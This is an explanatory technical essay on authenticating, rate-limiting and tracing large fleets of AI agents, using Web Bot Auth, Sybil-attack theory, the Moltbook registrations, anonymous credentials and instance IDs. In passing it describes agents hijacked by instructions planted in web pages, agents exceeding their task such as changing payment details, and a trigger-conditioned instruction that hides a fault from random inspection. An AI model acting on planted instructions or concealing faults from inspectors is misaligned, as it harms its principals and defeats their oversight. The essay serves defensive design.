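Someone building a system now can use token exchange with reasonable confidence, but the other details will probably change. Meunier and Major's draft already allows two ways of writing the same header because some operators adopted an earlier version.

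### What the carrier does when a request arrives

Web Bot Auth adds three headers to an ordinary web request. One contains the signature. Another lists which parts of the request the signature covers, when it was made, when it expires and the fingerprint of the key. The third gives an address where the operator publishes its keys. When instance 17 sends a booking, the carrier should go through these steps in order:

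1. **Find the key.** The carrier reads the address in the request and downloads the operator's key file, unless it has a recent copy.
2. **Verify the signature.** It selects the key with the matching fingerprint, rebuilds the signed text from the request and runs the verification procedure.
3. **Reject replays.** It checks the signature's dates and, if it requires a single-use number, makes sure it hasn't seen that number before.
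4. **Read the delegation.** It checks the token that names the importer, including who issued it, which service it is for and what it allows.
5. **Apply its own policy.** It decides whether to accept this booking from this customer.

#### Finding the right key

The carrier can't trust the address in a request until it has obtained a matching key from that address. Meunier and Major describe an attack on services that look up saved keys by fingerprint alone. A thief publishes a key on their own website and sends the carrier a request signed with it, and the carrier saves the key. The thief then signs a second request with the same key but gives the operator's address. The carrier finds the saved key, accepts the signature and attributes the request to the operator. The operator can't notice, because the carrier never downloads the operator's file. To prevent this, the carrier has to store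 every key together with the address it came from.

If the key file fails to download, Meunier and Major want services to treat the request as "unverified" rather than as having an invalid signature. When the operator's website is down, the carrier should keep using the keys it saved earlier, since otherwise one outage would shut out every agent the operator runs. But if the file loads and no longer contains one of those keys, the carrier should stop accepting that key.

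#### Stopping replays

The minimum signature in Web Bot Auth covers the carrier's domain and the address of the operator's keys, but not the page or the contents of the request. Anyone who sees such a request could copy its signature onto a different request to the same carrier until the signature expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. For example, someone with access to a badly protected log could use the signature from a price enquiry to make a booking.

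An operator can prevent this by also signing the type of request, the page and a fingerprint of the contents. Meunier and Major leave these optional because most automated visitors only read pages, and fingerprinting everything would slow down those that send large files. A carrier that accepts bookings should require all three, because otherwise a thief could keep the signature and change the delivery address.

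An exact copy of a booking would still pass, so the carrier also needs single-use numbers. If each of the 5,000 instances made 100 requests, the carrier would have to store 500,000 numbers until the signatures expired. At 64 bytes each, the size in the draft's examples, they would take up only 32 megabytes, so storage is not a problem. But the carrier's servers have to share one list, because otherwise an attacker could send the same booking to two servers.

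#### Reading the delegation and deciding

A valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at the operator's address signed the request. Meunier and Major deliberately leave out delegation, so if the operator uses one key for its 40 customers, the carrier needs a separate token to learn which of them is booking. The operator can put this token in another header and sign that header too, which prevents anyone from moving the token to a different request.

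Several signatures on one request don't prove delegation either. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent uses a browser that runs on another company's servers. The agent signs the request, and the browser company adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's. The signatures show that the browser company forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not whether the agent authorised the company to act for it.

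The last step depends on the business. The carrier might give prices to any agent with a valid signature, but accept bookings only for companies with a contract. Web Bot Auth is for honest operators that want websites to recognise them. The carrier should be wary of an address it has never seen, because a dishonest operator can abandon one address and set up another.

#### Speed and adoption

Meunier and Major note that every signature takes processor time and that there is a delay whenever the carrier has to download keys, but they give no timings. Prakash's tests of a similar check suggest that the processor time is well under a millisecond per signature. The download is probably much slower, but the carrier has to do it only once if all 5,000 instances come from one operator.

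A busy service can reduce the work by verifying one request and issuing a session token for later ones. Anyone who steals that token can use it, so it shouldn't last longer or allow more than the original signature did. A website can also leave the checks to a company that filters its traffic.

The evidence of adoption mostly shows which companies use signatures, not how widely they are used. The explainer *web-bot-auth* reports that OpenAI signs requests from its browsing agent Operator, that Google is experimenting with signatures, and that services from Cloudflare, Amazon and Vercel check them. It doesn't give the share of agent traffic that is signed. A carrier should therefore expect unsigned agents for years.

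### Visa's list of approved agents

Visa adds an approval step to this method with its Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025 according to PYMNTS's *Visa Introduces ‘Trusted Agent Protocol’ for AI Shopping*. The protocol uses the same type of signature to help shops tell approved shopping agents from other automated visitors.

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and uses the agent's public key to check the signature against it. VentureBeat reports that the shop, or a company that handles its web traffic, compares the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents. The protocol also defines signatures that help the shop recognise the customer and take payment.

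With plain Web Bot Auth, each shop has to decide which operators to trust. A small shop has little basis for that decision and may prefer to leave it to Visa, which already decides who can accept its cards. But the shop then depends on Visa's judgement, and a new operator needs Visa's approval before it can sell its agent to shoppers.

Approval applies to the agent, so it doesn't limit the number of copies. Suppose one person sends 1,000 copies of an approved agent to buy a limited-edition shoe. Every copy has a valid signature. The shop can enforce a limit of one pair per person only if it can tell that all 1,000 are buying for the same customer.

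Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard is also building Web Bot Auth into its Agent Pay system, and that American Express will use Web Bot Auth too. If all the card companies keep the same signature format, shops will need only one program to check signatures, though they may still have to consult a different list for each company.

### Agents that show no credential

Some agents never present a credential, because they work through an ordinary browser where the user is already logged in. They read the screen, click buttons and fill in forms. South warns that this bypasses the controls services have built for software that connects through their programming interfaces.

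The carrier then sees only a normal login by the importer's employee, so its logs are as unhelpful as those of the insurers whose agents use adjusters' logins. Kalyanasundaram points out that the agent can also do everything the employee can. It can change the company's payment details even if the employee asked it only to compare prices.

A missing signature doesn't help the carrier find such agents. Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major stress that the lack of a signature isn't evidence that a visitor is a machine, a person or someone trying to hide. A carrier that refused every unsigned request would lose most of its human customers. The carrier could instead look for unusually fast clicks or identical sessions, but an agent can slow down, and some people use software that fills in forms for them.

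For a visitor who hasn't logged in, the carrier can keep its existing protection and ask for a signature only where it needs one. Web Bot Auth has a standard way to ask, in which the website refuses the request and lists what the signature must cover. An honest agent can then sign and try again, but a person using a browser would see an error, so the carrier should do this only on addresses meant for software.

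For a logged-in customer, rules that work whether a person or an agent is clicking are safer. The carrier can limit how much one account books in an hour and ask for fresh approval before anyone changes the payment details or places an unusually large order. The approval request should go to something the agent doesn't control, because a code sent by email is little protection if the agent can read the employee's inbox. The carrier also has to keep these requests rare, or the employee will start approving them without reading, as Claude Code's testers did.

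The carrier can also give agents a reason to identify themselves. If the employee could authorise an agent to see only prices, that would be safer for the importer than sharing a full login. But the employee won't bother if setting it up takes a week, or if agents that identify themselves get worse prices or more refusals than ordinary customers.

Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol reduces anonymity, so some people will still prefer not to use it. The two warn that a key belonging to one person would let websites track that person. For private customers, they favour keys that represent a company or a service, so a shop may recognise the agent's operator without learning who the customer is.

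## Limiting all of one principal's agents together

Even if all of the importer's instances sign their requests correctly, the carrier can receive more requests than its servers can handle. Websites usually prevent this with a *rate limit*, a maximum number of requests in a given time. Suppose the carrier allows each instance 60 requests a minute. With 3,000 instances running at once, the fleet may send

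3,000 × 60 = 180,000 requests a minute

If the importer wants to send twice as many, it can start another 3,000 instances for about 24 dollars in hosting fees.

The carrier therefore has to set the limit on the importer itself, which is harder to multiply than its instances. If each instance makes 100 requests during its six minutes, the fleet needs 50,000 requests a minute at its peak. The carrier could allow the importer 60,000 a minute, however many instances share them. This works only if the importer can't pass as several importers.

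### Why one party can appear as many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this problem its name. The paper is about networks in which strangers' computers store files for one another. A user might keep copies on five machines for safety, but someone who controls all five can destroy every copy. Douceur distinguishes an *entity*, the real party, from an *identity*, the name or key it presents, and asks how anyone could tell that two identities belong to different entities.

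Douceur's model includes two conditions that favor the defender: every message arrives, and attackers can't overwhelm anyone with traffic. But all communication goes through a shared network, so nobody can see who is at the other end. Without an authority to consult, a carrier in this position can only test newcomers itself or rely on customers it has already accepted to vouch for them.

A test has to demand something that one party couldn't do many times over. For example, the carrier could send each newcomer a random number *y* and ask for two values *x* and *z* such that

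hash(*x*, *y*, *z*) ends in *n* zeros

when written in binary. The newcomer can only guess, and each extra zero doubles the expected number of guesses. The carrier can check the answer with a single calculation.

The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest customer to solve, perhaps a small firm with one old laptop. An attacker with ρ times that customer's computing power can solve ρ puzzles in the same time and pass as ρ customers. For example, a data centre with the power of 5,000 old laptops can pass as 5,000 firms.

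The carrier also has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise someone with one laptop can solve a puzzle under one name, then another under a second name, and so on indefinitely. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the carrier can give each newcomer a large file and keep asking for random pieces of it. This catches an attacker who deletes one file to make room for the next, but it also takes up most of the honest customers' disk space.

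Recommendations don't solve the problem. If the carrier accepts anyone whom ten existing customers vouch for, an attacker with ten identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Timing matters too, because if 1,000 honest customers test newcomers at different times, an attacker with one laptop can satisfy ten of them under one name, then the next ten under another, until it has 100 accepted identities.

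Douceur concludes that a system without an authority can escape the attack only if:

1. All parties have nearly the same resources.
2. Everyone tests all identities simultaneously, across the whole system.
3. Anyone who relies on recommendations requires more of them than there are dishonest parties in the system.

In 2002, Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. They are no more realistic for a carrier whose customers range from households to technology companies.

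The authority can be unofficial. A website that allows one account per internet address relies on the organisations that hand out addresses, and Douceur warns that a change in how they do so can remove the protection without anyone noticing. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for an authority to ensure that each party gets only one certificate. In practice this takes manual or in-person checks, which can be slow and expensive, and the authority also has to find and cancel stolen certificates.

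The proof shows that an attacker with enough resources can always appear as many parties, but it doesn't show that this is always worth the cost. A carrier can ask an authority who its customers are, or make extra identities cost more than they bring in.

### What happened at Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post, but humans could read. The software developer Simon Willison recorded the sign-up steps. A user told an agent to read a page of instructions, the agent registered and sent the user a link, and the user posted a tweet to prove ownership. An account could therefore exist before any human claimed it, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes connecting an account to a human as optional.

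Within days, Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then discovered that anyone could read the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the agents had about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site had no rate limit on registration, so a short program could add millions of accounts. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

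*Inside Moltbook* (eWeek, 2026) cites a post in which Gal Nagli, one of the researchers, reported registering 500,000 accounts with a single agent. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) gives the number as one million. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), Nagli told the reporter that registering a million accounts would take minutes.

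The case is strong evidence that the number of registered agents is a very poor measure of how many parties are behind them. If Nagli's 500,000 accounts were among the 1.5 million, one person's test created a third of the site's agents, and the average for everyone else was about 59 agents rather than 88. Even that average may not be typical, since a few owners could have had most of the accounts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) also found that only about 185,000 agents, 12% of those registered, posted or commented during the period it covered.

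The number of people behind the agents could be lower or higher than the 17,000 owners counted. It could be lower because owners verified themselves with an X account, and one person can open several. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined 18,651 owner accounts and found that 30.9% had no followers and 6.7% had automatically generated names. Some of these probably belonged to ordinary people who rarely use X, so the figures don't show how many were duplicates. The number could be higher because some people may never have claimed their registered agents.

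Li also found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, 32% of those collected in the site's first days. Almost all of these comments appeared on 5 February. When more than one of the four accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one operator was running them all. But their comments were more varied than usual, so Li does not rule out several operators. The four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

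The busiest of the four accounts wrote about 46,000 comments in one day, an average of 32 a minute. A limit of one comment a minute would have stopped that account. But registration was free, so the operator could have divided the same comments among 4,000 accounts, each posting about 12 times that day.

Moltbook kept growing after Wiz's report, and its homepage later showed more than 2.8 million agents. In March, Meta agreed to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

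### Shared quotas and spending caps

A freight carrier that has verified its customers can do better than Moltbook by giving the importer one quota and counting every instance's requests against it, using the token that identifies the importer.

The simplest quota starts again at zero every minute, but the importer could then send 60,000 requests in the last second of one minute and 60,000 in the first second of the next. A *token bucket* prevents this. The carrier gives the importer an imaginary bucket that holds up to 5,000 permits and refills at 1,000 a second. Each request uses one permit:

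permits now = min(5,000, permits before + 1,000 × seconds since the last update) − 1

If the bucket is empty, the carrier refuses the request or delays it. The importer can still average 60,000 requests a minute. If it starts all 5,000 instances at once, the first request from each can go through immediately, but later ones have to wait for the bucket to refill.

The per-instance limit is still useful within the shared limit, because without it one faulty instance repeating the same request could use up the whole quota and leave none for the other 2,999. With both limits, that instance can use at most 60 of the 60,000 requests.

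Total spending needs a separate cap. If each of 5,000 instances may spend 2,000 dollars, the fleet may spend 10 million. An importer that expects to pay 500 dollars a crate needs only 2.5 million, so it might ask the carrier to stop at 3 million. The carrier has to check the balance and reduce it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, it could check two 450-dollar bookings against the same 500-dollar balance and accept both. If the final price isn't known yet, the carrier can set aside the highest possible price and return the difference later.

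A carrier can only cap what the importer spends with that carrier. If the importer has a $3 million cap at each of 50 carriers, a hijacked fleet of its agents could spend $150 million. The importer needs a cap on the total, which its bank or the operator could enforce.

### Fees and deposits

A service that can't identify its customers can charge for each instance instead. If a free trial is worth 5 dollars to a fraudster, a fee of one cent would hardly deter them, since 5,000 copies would cost 50 dollars and bring in 25,000. A fee of 6 dollars would make the fraud unprofitable, but an honest firm would then pay 30,000 dollars to run 5,000 instances.

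A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest customers. If a fraudster gains *g* from each instance, and the service catches a fraction *p* of the fraudulent instances and keeps their deposits *D*, the fraud pays only if

*g* > *p* × *D*

If a fraud gains 5 dollars and the service catches half of all fraud, the deposit has to be at least 10 dollars. The service has to keep the deposit until it would have noticed the fraud. If it returned the money as soon as an instance stopped, a fraudster could reuse it for one instance after another, much as Douceur's attacker reuses one laptop. If noticing fraud takes 30 days and the importer runs its fleet daily, the deposits reach 1.5 million dollars, compared with at most 30,000 dollars at once if each were returned when its instance stopped. A single deposit for the whole fleet would be more practical, but the service would again need to know which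 instances belong together.

A small charge may not prevent bulk registration. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a system for registering and rating agents on public blockchains. Anyone can register an agent or leave a rating by paying a small network fee. The three blockchains in the study had 173,473 registrations by 13 May. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of the agents, with up to 182 in a single transaction. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum had both a valid description and at least one declared service. Base had the highest share of the three, at 15%.

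The software stops an agent's owner from rating that agent, but the owner can do so from a second blockchain account. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of the reviewers on Ethereum and 90.6% of those on Base as coordinated fakes. When they removed the flagged reviewers' ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid ratings left. They inferred the flags from how the accounts behaved, so some may be wrong, but we would expect this result from Douceur's argument about recommendations when identities cost almost nothing.

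### Anonymous tokens with a fixed number of uses

To enforce a quota, a service normally has to recognise the customer on every visit. The patient whose agents ask 40 pharmacies about a medicine may not want to be recognised. With *Privacy Pass*, a set of IETF protocols, an issuer checks the patient once and hands out tokens. A pharmacy can then confirm that a token is valid without learning who received it.

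Ordinary Privacy Pass tokens work only once, so a service that uses them to limit its users has to issue a token for every request (Yun and Wood, 2025, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC*). A fleet that made 500,000 requests would need 500,000 tokens. Yun and Wood proposed the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), which the issuer provides once and the user can present a fixed number of times at each site. According to *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026), a site can't link one use to another or to the moment of issue.

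In simplified form, the credential contains a secret number *s*. For its *i*th use at a site, the agent calculates a tag

*tᵢ* = F(*s*, name of the site, *i*)

where F is a function whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know *s*. The agent sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential and that *i* lies between 1 and the limit *N*. The site keeps a list of the tags it has seen and refuses any that appear twice. If *N* is 100, the holder can produce only 100 different tags for that site, so a 101st request has to repeat one. Unlike the number from a personhood credential, the tags don't let a shop recognise a returning customer.

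The limit also applies to copies, so 3,000 instances that share one credential still have only 100 valid tags between them. The instances have to coordinate which numbers they use, because two honest instances that both choose *i* = 17 will produce the same tag, and the site will refuse one of them. The principal can avoid this by giving each instance its own range of numbers. The issuer still has to make sure nobody gets two credentials, for example by requiring a personhood credential first.

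Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) argues for using credentials like these to limit AI agents without giving up users' privacy. But IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026) records that the working group stopped work on standardizing ARC on 22 July, because it couldn't find an attractive version that would prevent a quantum computer from linking a credential's uses. Otherwise, someone could save today's records and work out years later which visits came from the same person. The group is now looking at alternatives.

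Another design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, gives the user a balance of credits instead of a number of visits, which is useful if some requests use more credits than others. In Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo*, the server can't identify which user is spending credits.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft that uses ARC, acknowledges that anonymity prevents a site from keeping lists of blocked clients or auditing a particular client's behaviour. That may be acceptable to a pharmacy that only answers price enquiries.

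### Keeping one count on many servers

A large carrier receives requests on more than one server. Suppose it has 20, in several countries. If each enforces the importer's limit of 60,000 requests a minute without counting requests to the others, the fleet can send 1.2 million a minute. If each enforces a twentieth of the limit, the total is right, but a server that receives most of the fleet's traffic will refuse requests while the others have unused permits.

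The carrier could keep a single central count and have every server consult it before accepting a request. This is exact but slow, because a message across the Atlantic and back takes roughly 80 milliseconds, over 400 times as long as Prakash's Python program needed to check a signature. If the central counter fails, the carrier has to choose between refusing everyone and enforcing no limit.

To avoid the delay, the servers can count separately and exchange totals every two seconds. A fleet that sends 3,000 requests a second can then continue for up to two seconds after its bucket is empty. It could get as many as 6,000 requests through, 4,000 more than its allowance. The carrier can let the balance go below zero and make the fleet wait until the bucket has refilled, so the long-run average stays correct.

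The servers can also collect permits from the central counter in batches of 100, with each server getting another batch when it runs out. The central counter then handles about 10 messages a second from the importer's traffic instead of 1,000, and the fleet can never exceed its limit. But up to 2,000 permits may sit unused on quiet servers while a busy one rejects requests. Smaller batches leave fewer permits unused but require more messages.

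For price enquiries, the carrier can accept a count that is a few thousand too high, since the only harm is some extra work for its servers. It should count bookings and money exactly, or in batches. A booking takes long enough that the customer probably won't notice another 80 milliseconds.

### Choosing fair limits

One limit can't suit every customer. A household that books two crates a year needs perhaps 60 requests a minute, and the importer needs 60,000. Limiting everyone to 60 would make the service unusable for the importer, but allowing everyone 60,000 would let a fraudster with one stolen identity send that many too. The carrier could start new customers on a low limit and raise it after they have paid some bills, signed a contract or left a deposit.

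Limits on the operator are easier to enforce but can be unfair to its customers. If the carrier allowed the operator's 40 firms 60,000 requests a minute in total, one busy importer could use almost all of them. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* similarly argues that when a company vouches for many subscribers and only a few of them visit a given site, a limit on the whole company is ineffective and the site needs a limit for each agent's holder.

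The number of agents that one party registers can also be misleading. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found an account associated with the platform Nookplot that had received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. A rule against large registrants would have penalised those recipients.

Whatever limits the carrier chooses, some customers will consider whether they would get more by appearing as two. Let *A*(*x*) be the allowance for a principal that pays or deposits *x*. Splitting into two principals brings no advantage if

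*A*(*a*) + *A*(*b*) ≤ *A*(*a* + *b*)

An allowance proportional to payment meets this condition, because two half-sized customers get exactly what one full-sized customer would. A free allowance breaks it, because two customers get twice as much as one. But if the carrier offers no free allowance, people who only want to compare prices have to pay before they can ask. A reasonable compromise is a small free allowance worth less than another verified identity would cost, with any further allowance proportional to payment.

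### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Some parties pose as many separate customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

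The developers gained access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Even a limit of 100 exchanges a day per account would have allowed that network 2 million a day, enough to reach 16 million in just over a week.

This is only indirect evidence that tight limits drive people to acquire more identities. The developers' main obstacle was that Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China. The account also comes from Anthropic, which was describing its competitors in an announcement that argues for export controls. But Anthropic observed DeepSeek sending synchronised traffic from several accounts and thinks the purpose was partly to get more requests through, as someone facing a per-account limit would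 do.

Anthropic responded by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which the networks had exploited most often. It also built tools to detect accounts that act together. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

A carrier could look for the same signs and put suspicious customers under one shared limit. This would catch a fraudster who had bought 50 company identities with one card. It could also catch honest firms, since the operator's 40 customers run the same software on the same servers and may all start work at nine. A shared payment card is better evidence than shared servers, and a temporary shared limit does less damage than a ban if the carrier is wrong.

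## Tracing an action to one instance, and deciding which instances to inspect

Suppose the carrier has verified the importer and put all the importer's agents under one limit. One of the 5,000 instances books a crate of lamps with lithium batteries as ordinary furniture, and the crate catches fire in a warehouse. The carrier knows whom to bill, but neither company can tell which instance made the false declaration, so they can't find out why. An employee may have left the batteries out of the instructions, the instance may have misread a packing list, or a stranger may have planted instructions in a web page. Each cause needs a different fix, and planted instructions may change who pays. Until the importer finds the cause, its only safe response is to stop the whole fleet.

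If every copy has a number, the carrier can report that instance 1742 made the booking at 10:04. The importer can then look up that copy's instructions, its memory and the pages it read. If each instance reads and writes half a megabyte of text, the importer has to store 2.5 gigabytes per fleet, and it has to save the text before the operator clears the containers. The carrier doesn't need this text, but both companies' logs have to use the same number for the same copy. Otsuka and colleagues list matching records across companies as a requirement for delegation between agents.

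### An ID for each instance

A year before the paper on agent infrastructure, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed attaching an ID to each instance, which they define roughly as one user's chat session. They compare it to the tail number of an aircraft, which leads to the maintenance history of that particular plane. The ID has two parts. One is an identifier that names the system and the instance, such as "freight-agent-2:1742". The other is a set of attributes, and they suggest starting with three:

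- a system card, which is the developer's description of the system and its test results
- a database of incidents involving the system
- the IDs of the instance that started this one and of any instances it started

The links between instances are meant to help investigators. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies and has each make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call records, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could also trace internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

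IDs are more useful when one faulty agent disrupts many services. A carrier can block the agent by cancelling its access token, but this doesn't block the agent at other carriers. If ten carriers report the same ID, the operator can see that one instance is causing the problems at all of them.

An instance that runs for six minutes has almost no incident history of its own. Chan and colleagues would also allow incidents to be grouped by user, system version or shared instructions. Grouping by shared instructions is probably the most useful for the importer. If twelve instances misdeclare batteries and all of them used the same template for reading packing lists, the fault is probably in the template.

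A carrier can rely on an ID only if nobody has altered it on the way, forged it or attached a genuine one to a different instance. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and signatures prevent forgery. To keep a genuine ID from being attached to a different instance, the operator can sign the ID and the booking together. The carrier still has to trust the operator to number its instances honestly and keep the attributes up to date. Published information about AI systems can become outdated. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card.

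It isn't always obvious when a new instance begins. If a user reopens a saved session, Chan and colleagues would keep the old ID, because the earlier text still affects what the agent does. If the user asks for a second answer and continues from both, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the original. But a user can break the link by copying the text into a new session. An operator could look for copied text by comparing all of a user's sessions, but that would be invasive. Someone who runs agents on their own computer may have no operator to issue IDs.

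A permanent ID can also work like a tracking cookie if several websites record it. In the later infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues add that attackers could use leaked IDs to identify valuable agents and plant instructions on the sites those agents visit most. For these reasons, the 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. Agents without an ID would still have access to services, perhaps with a lower rate limit.

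### How often to leave a signed record

The ID helps an investigation only if a record connects it to the action. He et al. distinguish three levels of detail. An agent can sign once per session (when it connects), once per call (when it requests a price or a booking), or once per message. The table assumes that each record takes up one kilobyte, each of the 5,000 instances makes 100 calls, and each call involves ten messages.

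| Signed record | Storage for one fleet | Storage for a year of daily fleets | What the carrier can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | 5 megabytes | 1.8 gigabytes | Instance 1742 connected |
| Per call | 500 megabytes | 183 gigabytes | It requested this booking |
| Per message | 5 gigabytes | 1.8 terabytes | It wrote these exact words |

Even the largest of these would fit on an ordinary disk, so privacy is usually a better reason than storage to keep less. If the patient's agents sign every call instead of once per session, a pharmacy has proof of each medicine they asked about, not just proof that an agent visited. It can also connect those calls for as long as the agent keeps the same identifier. A court could demand these records, or someone could steal them.

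The Chinese system keeps a signed record of each call to a service that demands accountability. He and colleagues had not settled whether agents would also sign individual messages. Actions outside these calls leave no signed record, so an investigator would need ordinary evidence to trace them.

A carrier can get much of the benefit of signed messages from a single signature, by linking the messages in a chain. For each message *mᵢ*, both sides calculate

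*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁, *mᵢ*)

where H is a hash function. At the end, the instance signs the last result. If anyone later changes one message, every result after it changes too, and the signature no longer fits. However, an instance that crashes or disconnects before the end never signs. The carrier should therefore ask for a signature on the chain so far before it accepts a booking.

### When sub-agents share a key

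None of these records shows which copy acted if several copies sign with the same key, a limitation that He and colleagues admit for sub-agents in the Chinese system. An investigator who needs five minutes to check one copy's history would need more than eight hours to check 100 copies that share a key, but only five minutes if each copy had its own key.

Adding a number to each message doesn't solve this if the sub-agents write the number themselves. A hijacked sub-agent could sign with the shared key and give another copy's number. The importer might then stop that copy and leave the hijacked one running.

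The parent could instead create a key for each sub-agent and sign a statement that links the key to a number. Or the connector could do all the signing. If it could reliably tell which sub-agent was making a request, it could insert the right number before signing, and the sub-agents would never hold the key. Either way, the software has to isolate the copies from each other. If one sub-agent can read another's memory, it can take the other's key or make requests in its name.

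### Matching the check to the risk

Most of the fleet's half a million requests are price enquiries, where a mistake does little harm. The carrier can save its slower checks for the few requests where a mistake could be expensive. The amounts below are only examples.

| Risk | Example | What the carrier requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A price enquiry | A signature that leads to a verified principal |
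| Medium | A booking the importer can cancel free of charge | The instance's own credential and a signed record of the call |
| High | A booking over 2,000 dollars, or one nobody can cancel | All of the above, plus recent attestation |
| Very high | A payment over 10,000 dollars, or new bank details | All of the above, plus fresh approval from a named person |

To set the limits between the levels, the carrier can go through these steps:

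1. Estimate the largest loss that each type of request could cause.
2. Find out whether anyone can undo the action, and for how long.
3. Assign the request to a level, and move it up one if nobody can undo it.
4. Apply the limits to the principal's running total as well as to single requests.
5. Count how many approvals the limits would produce, and adjust them if there are too many.

Without the fourth step, a hijacked instance could split a $10,000 payment into twenty payments of $500. The fifth step keeps approval requests rare enough for people to read, unlike the ones Claude Code's testers received. If one instance in a thousand makes a very high-risk request, an employee gets only five of these requests in ten minutes.

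The approval has to name the amount, the recipient and the crate, or an instance could use it for a different payment. A delay can sometimes replace an approval. If the carrier holds every change of bank details for a day and notifies the importer, the importer can still reverse a change nobody intended.

Each level above the first adds a different protection. The instance's credential lets the importer find the copy later. Attestation can reveal altered software behind a valid credential, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a correctly issued certificate while running a compromised model. Of the three, only human approval might stop an approved agent that is following a stranger's instructions.

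A carrier might also accept a certificate from an outside auditor. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, the auditor searches a running agent's history for planted instructions and adds the result to the agent's ID. The auditor has to see the whole history, and the result goes out of date as soon as the agent reads something new. Certificates can also attract untrustworthy customers. The infrastructure paper by Chan and colleagues cites research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. The research found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

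### Inspecting a random sample

The carrier or the importer can also inspect some instances from the lower levels, to find faults that no single request reveals. If a fraction *p* of the fleet is faulty and an inspector examines *n* instances chosen at random, then

chance of finding at least one faulty instance ≈ 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the instances in a fleet of 5,000 are faulty, inspecting 300 at random gives a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of including at least one faulty instance. At five minutes each, the inspections take 25 hours, compared with 417 for the whole fleet. The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so 300 would also be enough for 50,000 instances if 1% were faulty.

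Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose only 5 of the 5,000 instances are faulty. Each of them escapes inspection with probability 1 − *n*/5,000, so

chance of missing all five ≈ (1 − *n*/5,000)⁵

With 300 inspections, the chance of finding at least one faulty instance is only 27%. To reach 95%, the inspector has to examine about 2,250 instances, almost half the fleet, and on average will still miss more than two of the five faulty ones. If only one instance is faulty, a 95% chance of finding it requires 4,750 inspections.

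A clean sample can therefore miss faulty instances. If 300 inspections find nothing, the importer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its instances are faulty, but that could still be almost 50 instances. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, their chance of finding a fault present in 1% of instances falls from 95% to 78% with 300 inspections, and they need about 600 inspections to get back to 95%.

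Sampling works well for finding a bad template or a faulty release, because the fault affects many copies and one example is usually enough to identify the cause. The importer can then search for every instance with the same template. Sampling works badly against an attacker who needs only one instance to change the bank details. The attacker can also hide the fault, for example with an instruction that takes effect only when a crate is worth more than 50,000 dollars. An inspector who checks the instance's bookings before the instruction takes effect will see nothing wrong.

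A dishonest firm could cheat more easily if it knew which instances the carrier would inspect, so the carrier should choose them itself, at random, after the instances have signed their records. It should inspect every very high-risk request and sample only the rest.

### Attesting thousands of devices at once

Engineers have worked on a similar problem with sensors, factory controllers and other small devices, which can form networks too large to check one by one. Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015), in *SEDA*, designed the first attestation scheme for such networks, which they call swarms. It works like this:

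1. Before the devices go into service, their operator gives each one a key and a signed statement of the fingerprint its software should have. Neighbouring devices exchange these statements and agree on a shared secret.
2. To start a check, the verifier sends a random number to one device. That device contacts its neighbours, which contact theirs. Each device treats the first one to contact it as its parent, so the network becomes a tree.
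3. Every device sends its parent a tag calculated from its current fingerprint and their shared secret. The parent uses the tag to check the fingerprint against the expected one.
4. Each parent adds up how many devices below it were checked and how many passed, and sends both totals to its own parent.
5. The first device signs the final totals. The verifier checks that signature and compares the totals with the number of devices it expected.

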